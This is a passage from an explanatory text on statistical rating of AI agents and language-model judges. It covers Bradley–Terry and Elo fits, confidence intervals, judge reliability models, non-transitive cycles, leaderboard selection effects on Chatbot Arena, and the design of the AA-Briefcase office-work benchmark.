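With ties included, a 70-point lead means an expected score of 60%. When the fit leaves ties out, the 120-point lead means A wins two thirds of the comparisons that have a winner. Both are true, but ratings from leaderboards that treat ties differently are not comparable.

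The ranking is often less sensitive. Wang and colleagues left out 250 of their 1,200 pairs because the judge had either declared a tie or changed its verdict when the order was reversed. Counting all 250 as ties did not change the ranking of the four models.

A single value of ν may not fit the data well either. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, Ameli and colleagues found that both extensions misjudged the frequency of ties by more than 10%. Giving each chatbot its own tie parameters reduced the error about a hundredfold. This suggests some pairs tie more often than expected from their strengths alone, perhaps because they write similar answers.

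### The scale anchor

Adding 500 points to every rating doesn't change any win probability. The results determine only the differences between ratings, so evaluators have to fix one point on the scale. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) sets one of its own models to 1,000. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which rates language models that play chess, poker and eight other games, first gave the weakest model a rating of 0.

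Setting the weakest model's rating to zero causes trouble when new models are added. If a new model is 80 points weaker than the weakest existing one, it becomes the new zero and every other rating rises by 80, even though none of those models has improved. When Plomecka and colleagues added 16 models, they instead kept the average rating of 15 unchanged entries at its earlier value.

The anchor also affects how uncertain the ratings look, because an agent's rating is really an estimate of its distance from the anchor. If two agents have played n matches and one wins a share p of them, the standard error of the gap is about

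174 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) points

With 100 matches and p = 0.6, the standard error is 35 points. If the anchor is so weak that the agent beats it 98% of the time, the standard error rises to 124, because two defeats in 100 matches are too few to estimate the rating gap precisely. Matches against other agents reduce both figures, but an anchor much weaker or stronger than the agents still makes every rating look less certain. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* therefore uses an anchor similar in strength to the models it compares, which keeps its 95% intervals at about ±30 to ±39 points.

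### How certain a rating is

A won 60 of its 100 matches against B, which gives it a lead of 70 Elo points, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 140. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many matches.

One way to calculate such intervals is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the whole evaluation. Scale AI's *How we compute the Elo-scale Rankings* describes the steps:

1. Draw matches at random from the real results until there are as many as before. Each match can come up more than once or not at all.
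2. Fit the ratings to this new set.
3. Repeat, for example 1,000 times.
4. For each model, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of its ratings. The rest form its 95% interval.

A formula is faster. The standard one measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls as the ratings move away from the best fit. A sharp fall means few other ratings could explain the results. But this assumes the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

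The sandwich estimator also uses the residuals, which are the differences between the results and the fitted probabilities. If A had a 60% chance of winning and won, the residual is 0.4. With H for the sharpness of the fall and M for the observed spread of the residuals,

variance = H⁻¹ × M × H⁻¹

The formula is called the sandwich estimator because M sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, M is about equal to H and the formula gives the standard result, but the interval reflects how much the results actually vary even if the model is wrong. Chiang and colleagues tested both methods and chose the sandwich estimator because its intervals were narrower with large samples. LMArena, the company that took over Chatbot Arena, later published rating software that calculates intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap. This and other improvements made it more than 30 times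 faster.

Intervals also show which ranks a model could plausibly hold. On its leaderboards, Arena, as the company is now called, gives each model a best and a worst rank:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

On the games leaderboard, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 416 to 432, Gemini 4 Argon's from 354 to 368, and Claude Fable 5.2's from 349 to 364. All other models are well below these three. Carbon's interval is above the others, so it ranks first. Argon's and Fable's intervals overlap, so either could be second, even though Argon leads by 5 points.

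### Repeated verdicts on the same tasks

These intervals are too narrow if the verdicts aren't independent. Suppose A's 60–40 record against B comes from ten tasks, with the judge comparing the same two submissions ten times on each. A consistent judge might have preferred A's submission every time on six tasks and B's every time on the other four. A different set of ten tasks could easily have favoured B.

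*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction for this. If each task has m verdicts with an average correlation of ρ, the evaluation needs more verdicts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the verdicts on each task always match, ρ is 1 and the factor is 10. The 100 verdicts then give only as much information as 10 independent ones, and the 95% interval around A's 70-point lead widens from ±70 to ±220 points. If ρ is 0.3, they give as much information as 27 independent verdicts, and the interval is ±134 points.

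The bootstrap can account for this by drawing whole tasks with all their verdicts instead of single matches. Wang and colleagues tried it on their 1,200 pairs, which came from 200 tasks with four proposals each. The intervals became 11% to 27% wider, as if the benchmark had lost between a fifth and two fifths of its pairs. The ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

The sandwich estimator can do the same by adding up the residuals within each group of related verdicts before squaring them. If ten identical verdicts each have a residual of 0.4, the residuals add up to 4, which is 16 when squared. Squaring each residual before adding would give only 1.6. *RankJudge* applies this to groups of verdicts on the same pair.

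Judging every pair in both orders creates the same risk. Wang and colleagues collected 2,400 verdicts from their judge but counted each pair once, because counting the two orders separately would have doubled the apparent sample size. Adding judges also doesn't replace adding tasks, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

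### Allowing for unreliable judges

The fits described so far treat every verdict as equally trustworthy. Chen and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to crowds of paid annotators, some of whom click at random. Their model, called Crowd-BT, gives each judge a reliability q, the probability that it picks the truly better option. If s is the Bradley–Terry probability that A's work is better than B's, the judge prefers A's work with probability

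observed rate = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

This is the earlier equation for a judge's pass rate, with q as both the sensitivity and the specificity. With s = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the observed rate is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The true gap is 241 points, but a fit that ignores the judge's errors gives only about 182.

The shrinkage is worst when the true gap is large. However much better A is, a judge with q = 0.9 prefers its work at most 90% of the time, so the apparent gap cannot exceed 382 points. A judge with q = 0.5 chooses at random, so the model gives its verdicts no weight. If q is close to 0, the judge is almost always wrong, so the model counts a verdict for A as evidence against A.

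A single observed rate isn't enough to determine q. A rate of 0.74 fits a perfectly reliable judge with s = 0.74 and a judge with q = 0.9 and s = 0.8 equally well. Crowd-BT therefore relies on having several judges. It first fits the strengths as if every judge were perfect. It then estimates each judge's reliability from how well its verdicts fit those strengths, refits the strengths using these estimates, and repeats. A few pairs with known answers can provide better starting values for q.

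Crowd-BT assumes that a judge is equally likely to err on easy and hard comparisons. Model judges tend to make more mistakes when two submissions are close in quality. In January 2026, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, proposed a model that reflects this. It gives each judge a sensitivity γ, which multiplies the rating gap:

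P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−γ(R_A − R_B)/400))

With a 200-point gap, a judge with γ = 1 prefers A's work 76% of the time, compared with 64% for γ = 0.5 and 91% for γ = 2. All three approach 100% as the gap grows. Doubling every γ and halving every gap would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the geometric mean of the judges' sensitivities at 1.

In simulations, 95% intervals from this model contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit contained it less often, and their coverage fell as the number of comparisons increased, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the error from treating all judges alike.

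Xu and colleagues then combined two strong judges with six weaker ones. The estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If two models were 200 points apart, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 would prefer the better model's work 51% of the time, and Kimi K2 would prefer it 98% of the time. The judge-aware fit had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary fit. However, the reference ranking came from a judge-aware fit to the full set of comparisons, which gave the judge-aware method an advantage.

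A fairer test used human votes from older Chatbot Arena data as the reference. Ten model judges compared the chatbots' answers, and the rank correlation with the human ranking of the top 20 was 0.996 for the judge-aware fit and 0.970 for the ordinary one. The researchers point out that their method correctly put GPT-4 first instead of third. But GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, while each model's interval was about ±0.21, so the two were practically tied.

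On this data, the reported intervals were 5% narrower in the judge-aware fit than in the ordinary one. This doesn't show greater precision, because the ratings were also closer together. The distance from the best model to the worst was 1.31 in the judge-aware fit and 1.93 in the ordinary one. Relative to that distance, the judge-aware intervals were about 40% wider.

Crowd-BT and the judge-aware framework both give more weight to judges that agree with the ranking computed from all the verdicts. This often works. *Who can we trust?*, which tests a similar model on summaries, found a correlation of 0.72 between a judge's estimated reliability and its agreement with humans. Reliable judges also produced fewer cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But neither method can correct a bias that most judges share. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own model, which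 also gives a judge the same sensitivity for every kind of task.

### Choosing the next match

A match between evenly matched agents provides about five times as much information about their rating gap as a match that one agent would win 95% of the time. This is because the formula for the standard error contains p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given agent wins. This product is 0.25 in the first case and 0.0475 in the second.

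On Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues chose the pairs of models that would narrow the intervals most. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a certain precision, compared with 6,800 when pairs were chosen at random. For the ratings, the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. Because the method overrepresents some pairs, the fit weights each vote by 1 divided by the probability of choosing that pair.

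Plomecka and colleagues also decide when to stop. In most of their games, two models play up to 20 matches in each order, because moving first can be an advantage. The limit is 40 in two games and 100 in poker. About every four minutes, a program goes through these steps for each game:

1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished matches.
2. For each pair, it divides the rating gap by its standard error and converts the result into a confidence c that the stronger model is really ahead.
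3. If c is at most 0.95, the pair keeps its full target. Above that, the program multiplies the target by 1 − x³, where x = (c − 0.95) / 0.05.
4. It requests new matches for pairs that are still below their targets.

For A's 60–40 record against B, the gap is about twice its standard error, so c is about 0.98. Then x is 0.6, and the pair's target falls to 1 − 0.216 = 78% of its full value. If the full target were 100 and the pair had played 60 matches, it would need 18 more. At a confidence of 0.99, the target would be 48 and the pair would need no more matches. If later results lowered the confidence, the target would rise again.

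By November 2026, 39 models had played 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 needed to give every scheduled pair its full target. This reduced the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of their target, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. The researchers chose the full targets for practical reasons, and lower targets would have made the overall saving smaller.

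A replay of an earlier chess tournament is better evidence, because all 18 models had played a full tournament of 6,120 matches. The scheduler used only 1,462 of those matches, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with the full tournament's. It found the same top five as the full tournament in every run, while spreading the same number of matches evenly over all pairs did so in only 55% of runs. The researchers had no complete tournament for the other nine games.

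In the two team games, where two copies of one model play against two copies of another, the scheduler recorded each match as four independent results, although those results were related. It therefore treated pairs as settled too early. In simulations of one of these games, the wrong model was ahead in 1.68% of settled pairs, compared with 0.26% when the scheduler counted each match once. The mistake also inflated the savings in these two games, but the other eight saved almost the same share, 61.9%.

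Game players can always play another match, but an evaluation of memos or spreadsheets has a limited number of tasks. Once the judge has compared two agents' work on all of them, further comparisons mostly repeat earlier verdicts. To provide new evidence, the agents would have to redo the tasks or attempt new ones, which usually costs far more than another call to the judge.

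## When Elo ratings mislead

Giving each agent one Elo rating assumes that its strength is the same against every opponent and on every task, that the pool of agents and tasks stays stable, and that the judge prefers better work. If any of these assumptions fails, the ratings can still look precise, because the width of their confidence intervals depends mainly on how many comparisons the judge has made.

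### A cycle behind three ratings

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three agents 100 times. A beats B in 60% of the comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. These results form a cycle, so any ranking has to put at least one agent above another that usually beats it. The Bradley–Terry fit produces a ranking anyway:

| Result | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 48% |
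| B beats C | 70% | 58% |
| C beats A | 55% | 43% |

B ranks first, 12 points ahead of A and 58 ahead of C, because the fit reproduces each agent's total wins (110 for B, 105 for A and 85 for C). The ratings don't show that the judge usually preferred A's work to B's, which is what matters to a law firm choosing between those two. More comparisons at the same win rates would only make B's lead look more certain.

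C's 55% win rate against A is only one standard error (5 points) above 50%, so C's lead could be luck. But the other two results imply that A should beat C 78% of the time, and luck can't plausibly explain why A won only 45%. Readers could spot such a gap if the leaderboard also published the win rate for every pair.

A consistent judge can still produce a cycle between agents. Suppose the judge ranks the agents A > B > C on a legal memo, B > C > A on a spreadsheet, and C > A > B on a slide deck. Each ranking makes sense on its own, but A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A single rating per agent can't show that the agents are good at different things.

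### Cycles within a single task

If the cycle occurs on a single task, the judge's verdicts contradict each other. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a fixed opponent. They tested four groups of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4% to 8% of the prompts produced a cycle, most often when all three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21% to 23%, little better than the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

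Some later judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when judging long answers to questions, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of testable cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the problem is common and gets worse with weaker judges.

Position bias seems to cause much of the cycling in model judges' preferences, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* kept only the groups of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both presentation orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a cycle. However, in some settings the filter removed most of the groups, leaving as few as 117 of 800.

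Over many prompts, the contradictions largely cancelled out. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of their 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair in both orders. But the rankings still depended on which model served as the fixed opponent. Across the 20 rankings, one for each opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same position, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. This measure is strict, because one swap between neighbours changes two positions. The differences in win rate behind these changes could be small. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%.

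Xu and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Judging both orders and averaging the preferences reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with using one random order. It slightly increased them for GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason first reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse.
- Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, after adjusting for length.

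The fit doesn't remove the contradictions, but it spreads their effect over many opponents. To make fewer comparisons, the researchers also tested a version that places a new model by something like a binary search, choosing opponents near its current rating. On a leaderboard of 20, the new model needs only five opponents, and the resulting rankings were almost as good.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports that giving a separate verdict on each checklist item also reduces cycles but doesn't eliminate them. It notes that a cycle among weak answers may be harmless if one answer still beats all the others.

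### Changes in tasks and competitors

If agents have different strengths, their Elo ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose agent A wins 70% of comparisons with agent B on legal memos, and B wins 65% on spreadsheets. With equal numbers of each task, A wins 52.5% overall and leads by 17 Elo points. If spreadsheets make up 80% of the tasks, A wins only 42% and trails by 56 points, although neither agent has changed.

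Repeated tasks can distort Elo ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 17 models on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. The judge ranked itself first, but fell well down the Elo ranking after the researchers added 250 copies of prompts on which it had done badly. In a simulation where developers kept releasing whichever model would get the highest Elo rating, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the prompts overrepresented.

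Changing the pool of agents can also reorder it. In the cycle above, B leads A by 12 points, but without C, A would lead B by 70. A's developer could also take first place by entering an identical copy of A. With 100 comparisons per pair, and an even split between the two copies, the totals would be:

- A: 60 wins against B, 45 against C and 50 against its copy, or 155
- B: 40 against each copy of A and 70 against C, or 150
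- C: 55 against each copy of A and 30 against B, or 140

A would now lead B by about 9 points. If the results fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, a copy would have this effect only by chance.

Retiring an agent can distort the ranking if the tasks change afterwards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) simulated four models over 2,000 comparisons while the tasks shifted from mostly one type to mostly another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because its rating still reflected the old tasks. Arena's prompts have shifted too, with those in languages other than English rising from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

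Liu and colleagues propose ratings designed to be unaffected by duplicate prompts. They treat evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a prompt and two others choose models. The prompt player gains by separating the two models, and the model players gain mainly by winning. A model's rating is how much a model player would gain or lose by switching to it at an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Duplicate prompts add no new choices, so with a suitable rule for choosing among equilibria, the ranking stayed the same even with 500 extra prompts. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops a related method that is also unaffected by copies.

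These ratings may depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the strongest models, and they require a verdict for every pair of models on every prompt. They also ignore repetition, which isn't always desirable. A law firm that handles four contract reviews for every financial model it builds may want contract reviews to make up 80% of the test.

### Treating tasks as voters

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, suggest borrowing from the theory of voting. Each task "votes" by ranking the agents, and a voting rule combines the votes. The tasks can use different scales, because only the order of the agents on each one matters. The evaluator can also choose a rule for its known properties:

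- If one agent beats every other agent on a majority of tasks, it wins. Such an agent is called a Condorcet winner.
- Adding a near-copy of an agent doesn't change the order of the others.
- If two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, so does the combined set.

Adding copies of one agent to the pool can change the Bradley–Terry ratings of the others. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. Ratings fitted to these three rates predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the many close matches against B outweigh the result between A and C.

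No rule that always names a definite winner can have both the first and third properties in the list. The researchers favour a method called maximal lotteries, which has all three but assigns each agent a probability instead of naming a definite winner. It chooses the probabilities so that an agent drawn at random according to them would, on balance, at least break even against any opponent.

In the cycle between A, B and C, A beats B by 20 points, B beats C by 40, and C beats A by 10. In a three-agent cycle, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 40/70, or 57%, and C gets 29%. B, which the Bradley–Terry fit ranked first, gets the lowest probability, 14%. All three agents are in the winning group, which makes the cycle visible. To rank a larger pool, the method removes the winning group and repeats the calculation for the rest.

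On AgentBench, a benchmark with eight kinds of agent tasks, this gave mostly the same ranking as the official scores. In the board game Diplomacy, some voting rules predicted the order of human players significantly better than Elo, but one did significantly worse. The differences were small, as every method misordered an average of about 8.4 to 8.8 of the 21 pairs of players in a game.

Voting also has drawbacks. A ranking doesn't reflect how much better one submission is than another, so a tiny improvement counts as much as avoiding a disastrous mistake. One of the rules, Kemeny–Young, quickly becomes impractical to compute as the number of agents grows. The resulting order also has no measure of uncertainty, a problem that Lanctot and colleagues leave to future research. A buyer may also find a three-way group of winners unhelpful. For a benchmark, the simplest use of the method may be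 to check whether there is a cycle behind a Bradley–Terry ranking.

### Four ranking systems on the same votes

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared Elo's update rule with Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko attaches an uncertainty to each rating and gives less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. The Markov chain method ranks models by where many hypothetical walkers end up after moving between models, usually towards the winner of a match.

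Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, used human votes from two sources. Chatbot Arena supplied 244,978 comparisons among 57 models, spread very unevenly. A smaller set, SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons spread almost evenly over 11 models. The researchers fitted each system to three quarters of the votes and predicted the wins in the rest. They also took triples where one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, and counted how often the ranking kept that order:

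| System | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo predicted the Arena votes best, but the researchers still advise against it because its results varied most with its settings. The best value of K was below the usual 32. Shuffling the matches didn't fully solve the problem. Two runs of 10,000 shuffles each ranked two of the SLAM models differently, though this may only mean that the two were nearly equal.

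The researchers recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for small or balanced ones. In Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, co-author Jason Mars warns that a newcomer who beats a grandmaster isn't necessarily the best player, and that finding out takes many games. An evaluator with a model judge can usually give newcomers more matches, which weakens the case for Glicko. All four systems predicted about equally well on the balanced SLAM votes.

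### Publishing the best of many variants

Even a good rating system can't correct for results that nobody publishes. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Developers could test several variants there and publish only the best score. Because ratings depend partly on luck, the highest of many scores is usually too high. Many of the researchers were from Cohere, a developer that also has models on Chatbot Arena.

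To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but they report inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another.

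Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades as new votes arrive. It added that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, that any developer may test variants privately, and that a larger gain must come from a better model. Arena also promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

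Arena's estimate is plausible if luck is the only difference between the variants. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 Elo points. The luckiest of 50 equally good variants would, on average, be rated about 14 points too high (2.25 standard errors). If the final rating combined those votes with 27,000 new ones, about a tenth of that error would remain.

Even an 11-point gain can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 56 points. If the models were evenly spaced, 11 points would move a model up three or four places. So the gain can be small in points, as Arena argues, and still change the ranking, as Singh and colleagues argue.

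Hays and colleagues prove that developers can also benefit from openly submitting several copies of a model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. Each copy gives the developer another chance at a high score by luck, even if every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model. Their remedy is to have developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models concerned receive the lowest of their scores. A lucky copy then gains almost nothing, but an honest developer that misjudges its own models may lose points.

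The selection problem can be worse on leaderboards with a model judge. Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep asking new questions, whereas a benchmark with 100 fixed tasks reuses the same ones. Judging the same submissions again removes some of the judge's randomness, but a variant that happens to suit those tasks keeps its advantage. With 100 comparisons against one opponent, the standard error is about 35 points, so the luckiest of ten equally good variants would be rated about 54 points too high if their results were independent. If the tasks and the judge are public, a developer can test hundreds of variants privately.

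Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning examples from 0 to 70% increased its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge. The objection is fair, but those features make the experiment more relevant to model-judged leaderboards. Complaints about unequal shares of votes and user data matter less for such leaderboards, because they have no crowd of users.

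### Preferred answers and correct answers

Ratings would also mislead if judges preferred work that merely looked better. Remeli and Hardt tested this in *Correct Looks Better* (June 2026), using five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, collected free-form answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark, and had a judge compare pairs of answers without seeing the solution. They then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

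With the small model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, these shares of model pairs were in the wrong order:

| Benchmark | Subject | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many fields | 6.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 7.4% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level problems | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 20.0% |

On the first four benchmarks, the rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.9. SimpleQA is the most interesting case because the judge answered only 4.9% of its questions correctly. When the same judge marked answers one at a time as right or wrong, 38.2% of the pairs were in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as when it compared answers. Comparison also worked better for two of the three other weak judges on this benchmark. With the strong judge o3, marking answers separately was slightly better on average.

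Correcting for style and for bias towards the judge's own model family barely changed the rankings. This is surprising because in almost 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Rankings based on those comparisons alone still put only 16% of pairs in the wrong order. One reason is that weaker models often kept repeating themselves after their final answer, which lowered their chance of winning. In an experiment with o3, when both answers were right or both were wrong, adding repetition to one cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. Repetition made no clear difference when only one answer was correct.

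These results are good evidence that even a weak judge's preferences can track correctness. But Remeli and Hardt leave open whether this extends to work without a known answer. A judge may recognise the right solution to a short problem, but it can't tell from the Larkfield memos alone that B is wrong about the largest customer. Its preference for a memo's structure may also outweigh a serious error in one sentence.

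The models in the test also ranged from weak to strong and differed in accuracy by at least one percentage point. Leading agents may be much closer in accuracy. Repetition was a useful clue to quality only because worse models repeated themselves more. It stops being useful once every agent avoids it, and developers can train agents to show signs of quality that no longer go with correct work. The study didn't test models trained to win comparisons.

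### A rating has no pass mark

Remeli and Hardt write that a ranking "does not detect collective incompetence". Suppose a lawyer would accept 4% of agent A's memos and 2% of agent B's. A could still win 70% of the comparisons because its unacceptable memos contain fewer mistakes than B's, and it would then lead by 147 Elo points. A would have the same lead if the lawyer accepted 96% of its memos and 90% of B's, as long as it still won 70% of the comparisons.

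A rise in Elo rating from one agent to the next doesn't show whether the newer agent is good enough to use. If one agent is rated 1600 and its successor 1900 on the same scale, judges should prefer the successor's work about 85% of the time. But if the older agent's memos invent figures, the successor could gain hundreds of points by inventing fewer, while still inventing some.

Adding human work to the comparisons sets only a rough standard. If an agent usually loses to memos that a lawyer considers just good enough to send to a client, it probably isn't ready for client work. But winning wouldn't prove that the agent is ready, because the judge might prefer a polished memo with a fatal error to a plain one without it. Measuring the share of an agent's work that is usable requires checking individual submissions against a standard.

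## A benchmark that combines rubrics and Elo ratings

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work from Artificial Analysis, grades agents against a rubric, has judges compare their work, and merges the results into a single Elo rating. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the combination is meant to expose work that looks polished but is wrong or poorly reasoned. A judge that only compared the two Larkfield memos might miss memo B's mistake about the largest customer, and a rubric alone would give no credit for good advice its author hadn't foreseen.

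### From project to submission

The benchmark has 91 tasks across four projects, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. Each project covers several simulated weeks, with two to five tasks a week. A task may call for a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up, and the agent has to search hundreds of files to complete it. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files in total, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some files contradict each other, and some requirements appear only in the files.

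Agents complete each task in a separate run of up to 500 turns, without internet access. For later weeks, Artificial Analysis may supply standard versions of the earlier work, so a bad forecast in week one doesn't spoil an agent's presentation in week three. This keeps the tasks independent, but it means that AA-Briefcase, unlike DeliverBench, doesn't test whether an agent's own mistakes build up over a project.

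Each agent gets one attempt per task, probably because of the cost. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, or about $2,800 for the whole benchmark. The tasks, files and rubrics are private. A fifth project, on due diligence, is public as an example and doesn't count towards the results.

### Three kinds of verdict

Judges give three kinds of verdict on a submission:

- Rubric: does it pass a particular check? The checks cover whether the agent followed the instructions, found the hidden requirements, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions.
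- Analytical quality: which of two submissions for the same task has the deeper and better-supported analysis?
- Presentation: which of the two looks more professional?

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the rubric checks. A newer panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash handles the comparisons. One judge drawn from the relevant panel gives each verdict. This costs about a third as much as using all three, and it spreads each judge's biases over many verdicts. But unlike a majority vote, it can't correct one judge's wrong verdict.

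The same judge grades a given rubric check for every agent, so all agents face the same standard on that check. Suppose Claude passes 70% of borderline submissions on a check about citations, and Gemini passes 50%. If Claude graded agent A's work and Gemini graded agent B's, A would have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its work. Comparisons don't need this rule, because one judge sees both submissions.

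The drawback is that when a judge misreads a check, the error affects every agent, and adding more agents doesn't average it out. The rule also makes the rubric panel hard to update, because a new judge would have to regrade all earlier submissions to keep old and new pass rates comparable. This may be why Artificial Analysis replaced the comparison judges in September 2026 but kept the older rubric judges.

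Presentation ratings probably reflect more than the judges' taste. At launch, the two models with the highest presentation ratings, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, viewed images of their own work and other files 21 and 12 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks, so it often submitted files it had never looked at.

### Turning checks into matches

A rubric produces pass rates, while comparisons produce wins, losses and ties. To combine them, Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into synthetic matches, in which a program compares two agents' existing results and no judge is involved. The methodology doesn't give the exact rule for deciding a match, and the choice matters. Two simple rules would be:

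- By check: an agent wins if it passes a check that the other fails. If both pass or both fail, they tie.
- By task: the agent that passes more of a task's checks wins.

Suppose agent A passes 60% of all checks and agent B passes 50%. Under the first rule, with ties as half-wins, A's score is always 50% plus half the difference in pass rates, which here is 55%. That gives A a lead of 35 Elo points. Under the second rule, the result depends on how the passes are distributed across tasks. If A passes six of ten checks on every task and B passes five, A wins every match and its Elo lead has no finite value. If A instead passes all ten on half of the tasks and two on the rest, each agent wins half the matches and their ratings are equal.

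Artificial Analysis then fits the results with Crowd-BT, the version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. It estimates the judges' reliability from past verdicts, separately for analysis and for presentation. It makes no such allowance for the synthetic matches, because a fixed calculation decides them.

But model judges produced the rubric verdicts in that calculation, and they make mistakes too. Judges with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would shrink the 10-point difference between A and B to 7 points, and A's lead under the first rule from 35 Elo points to 24. The fit widens the gaps from comparisons to correct for judges' errors but leaves the gaps from the rubric too small, so correctness may count for somewhat less in the combined rating than it should.

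The combined rating comes from a maximum-likelihood fit, and the methodology gives no weights for the three parts. If they count equally, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose B wins 65% of the comparisons on presentation and 55% of those on analysis, but only 40% of the synthetic matches. Its average is 53%, which puts it about 23 Elo points ahead of A even though A did better on the rubric. AA-Briefcase has no veto to prevent this, and the problem would be visible only in the separate results.

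### What the rating leaves out

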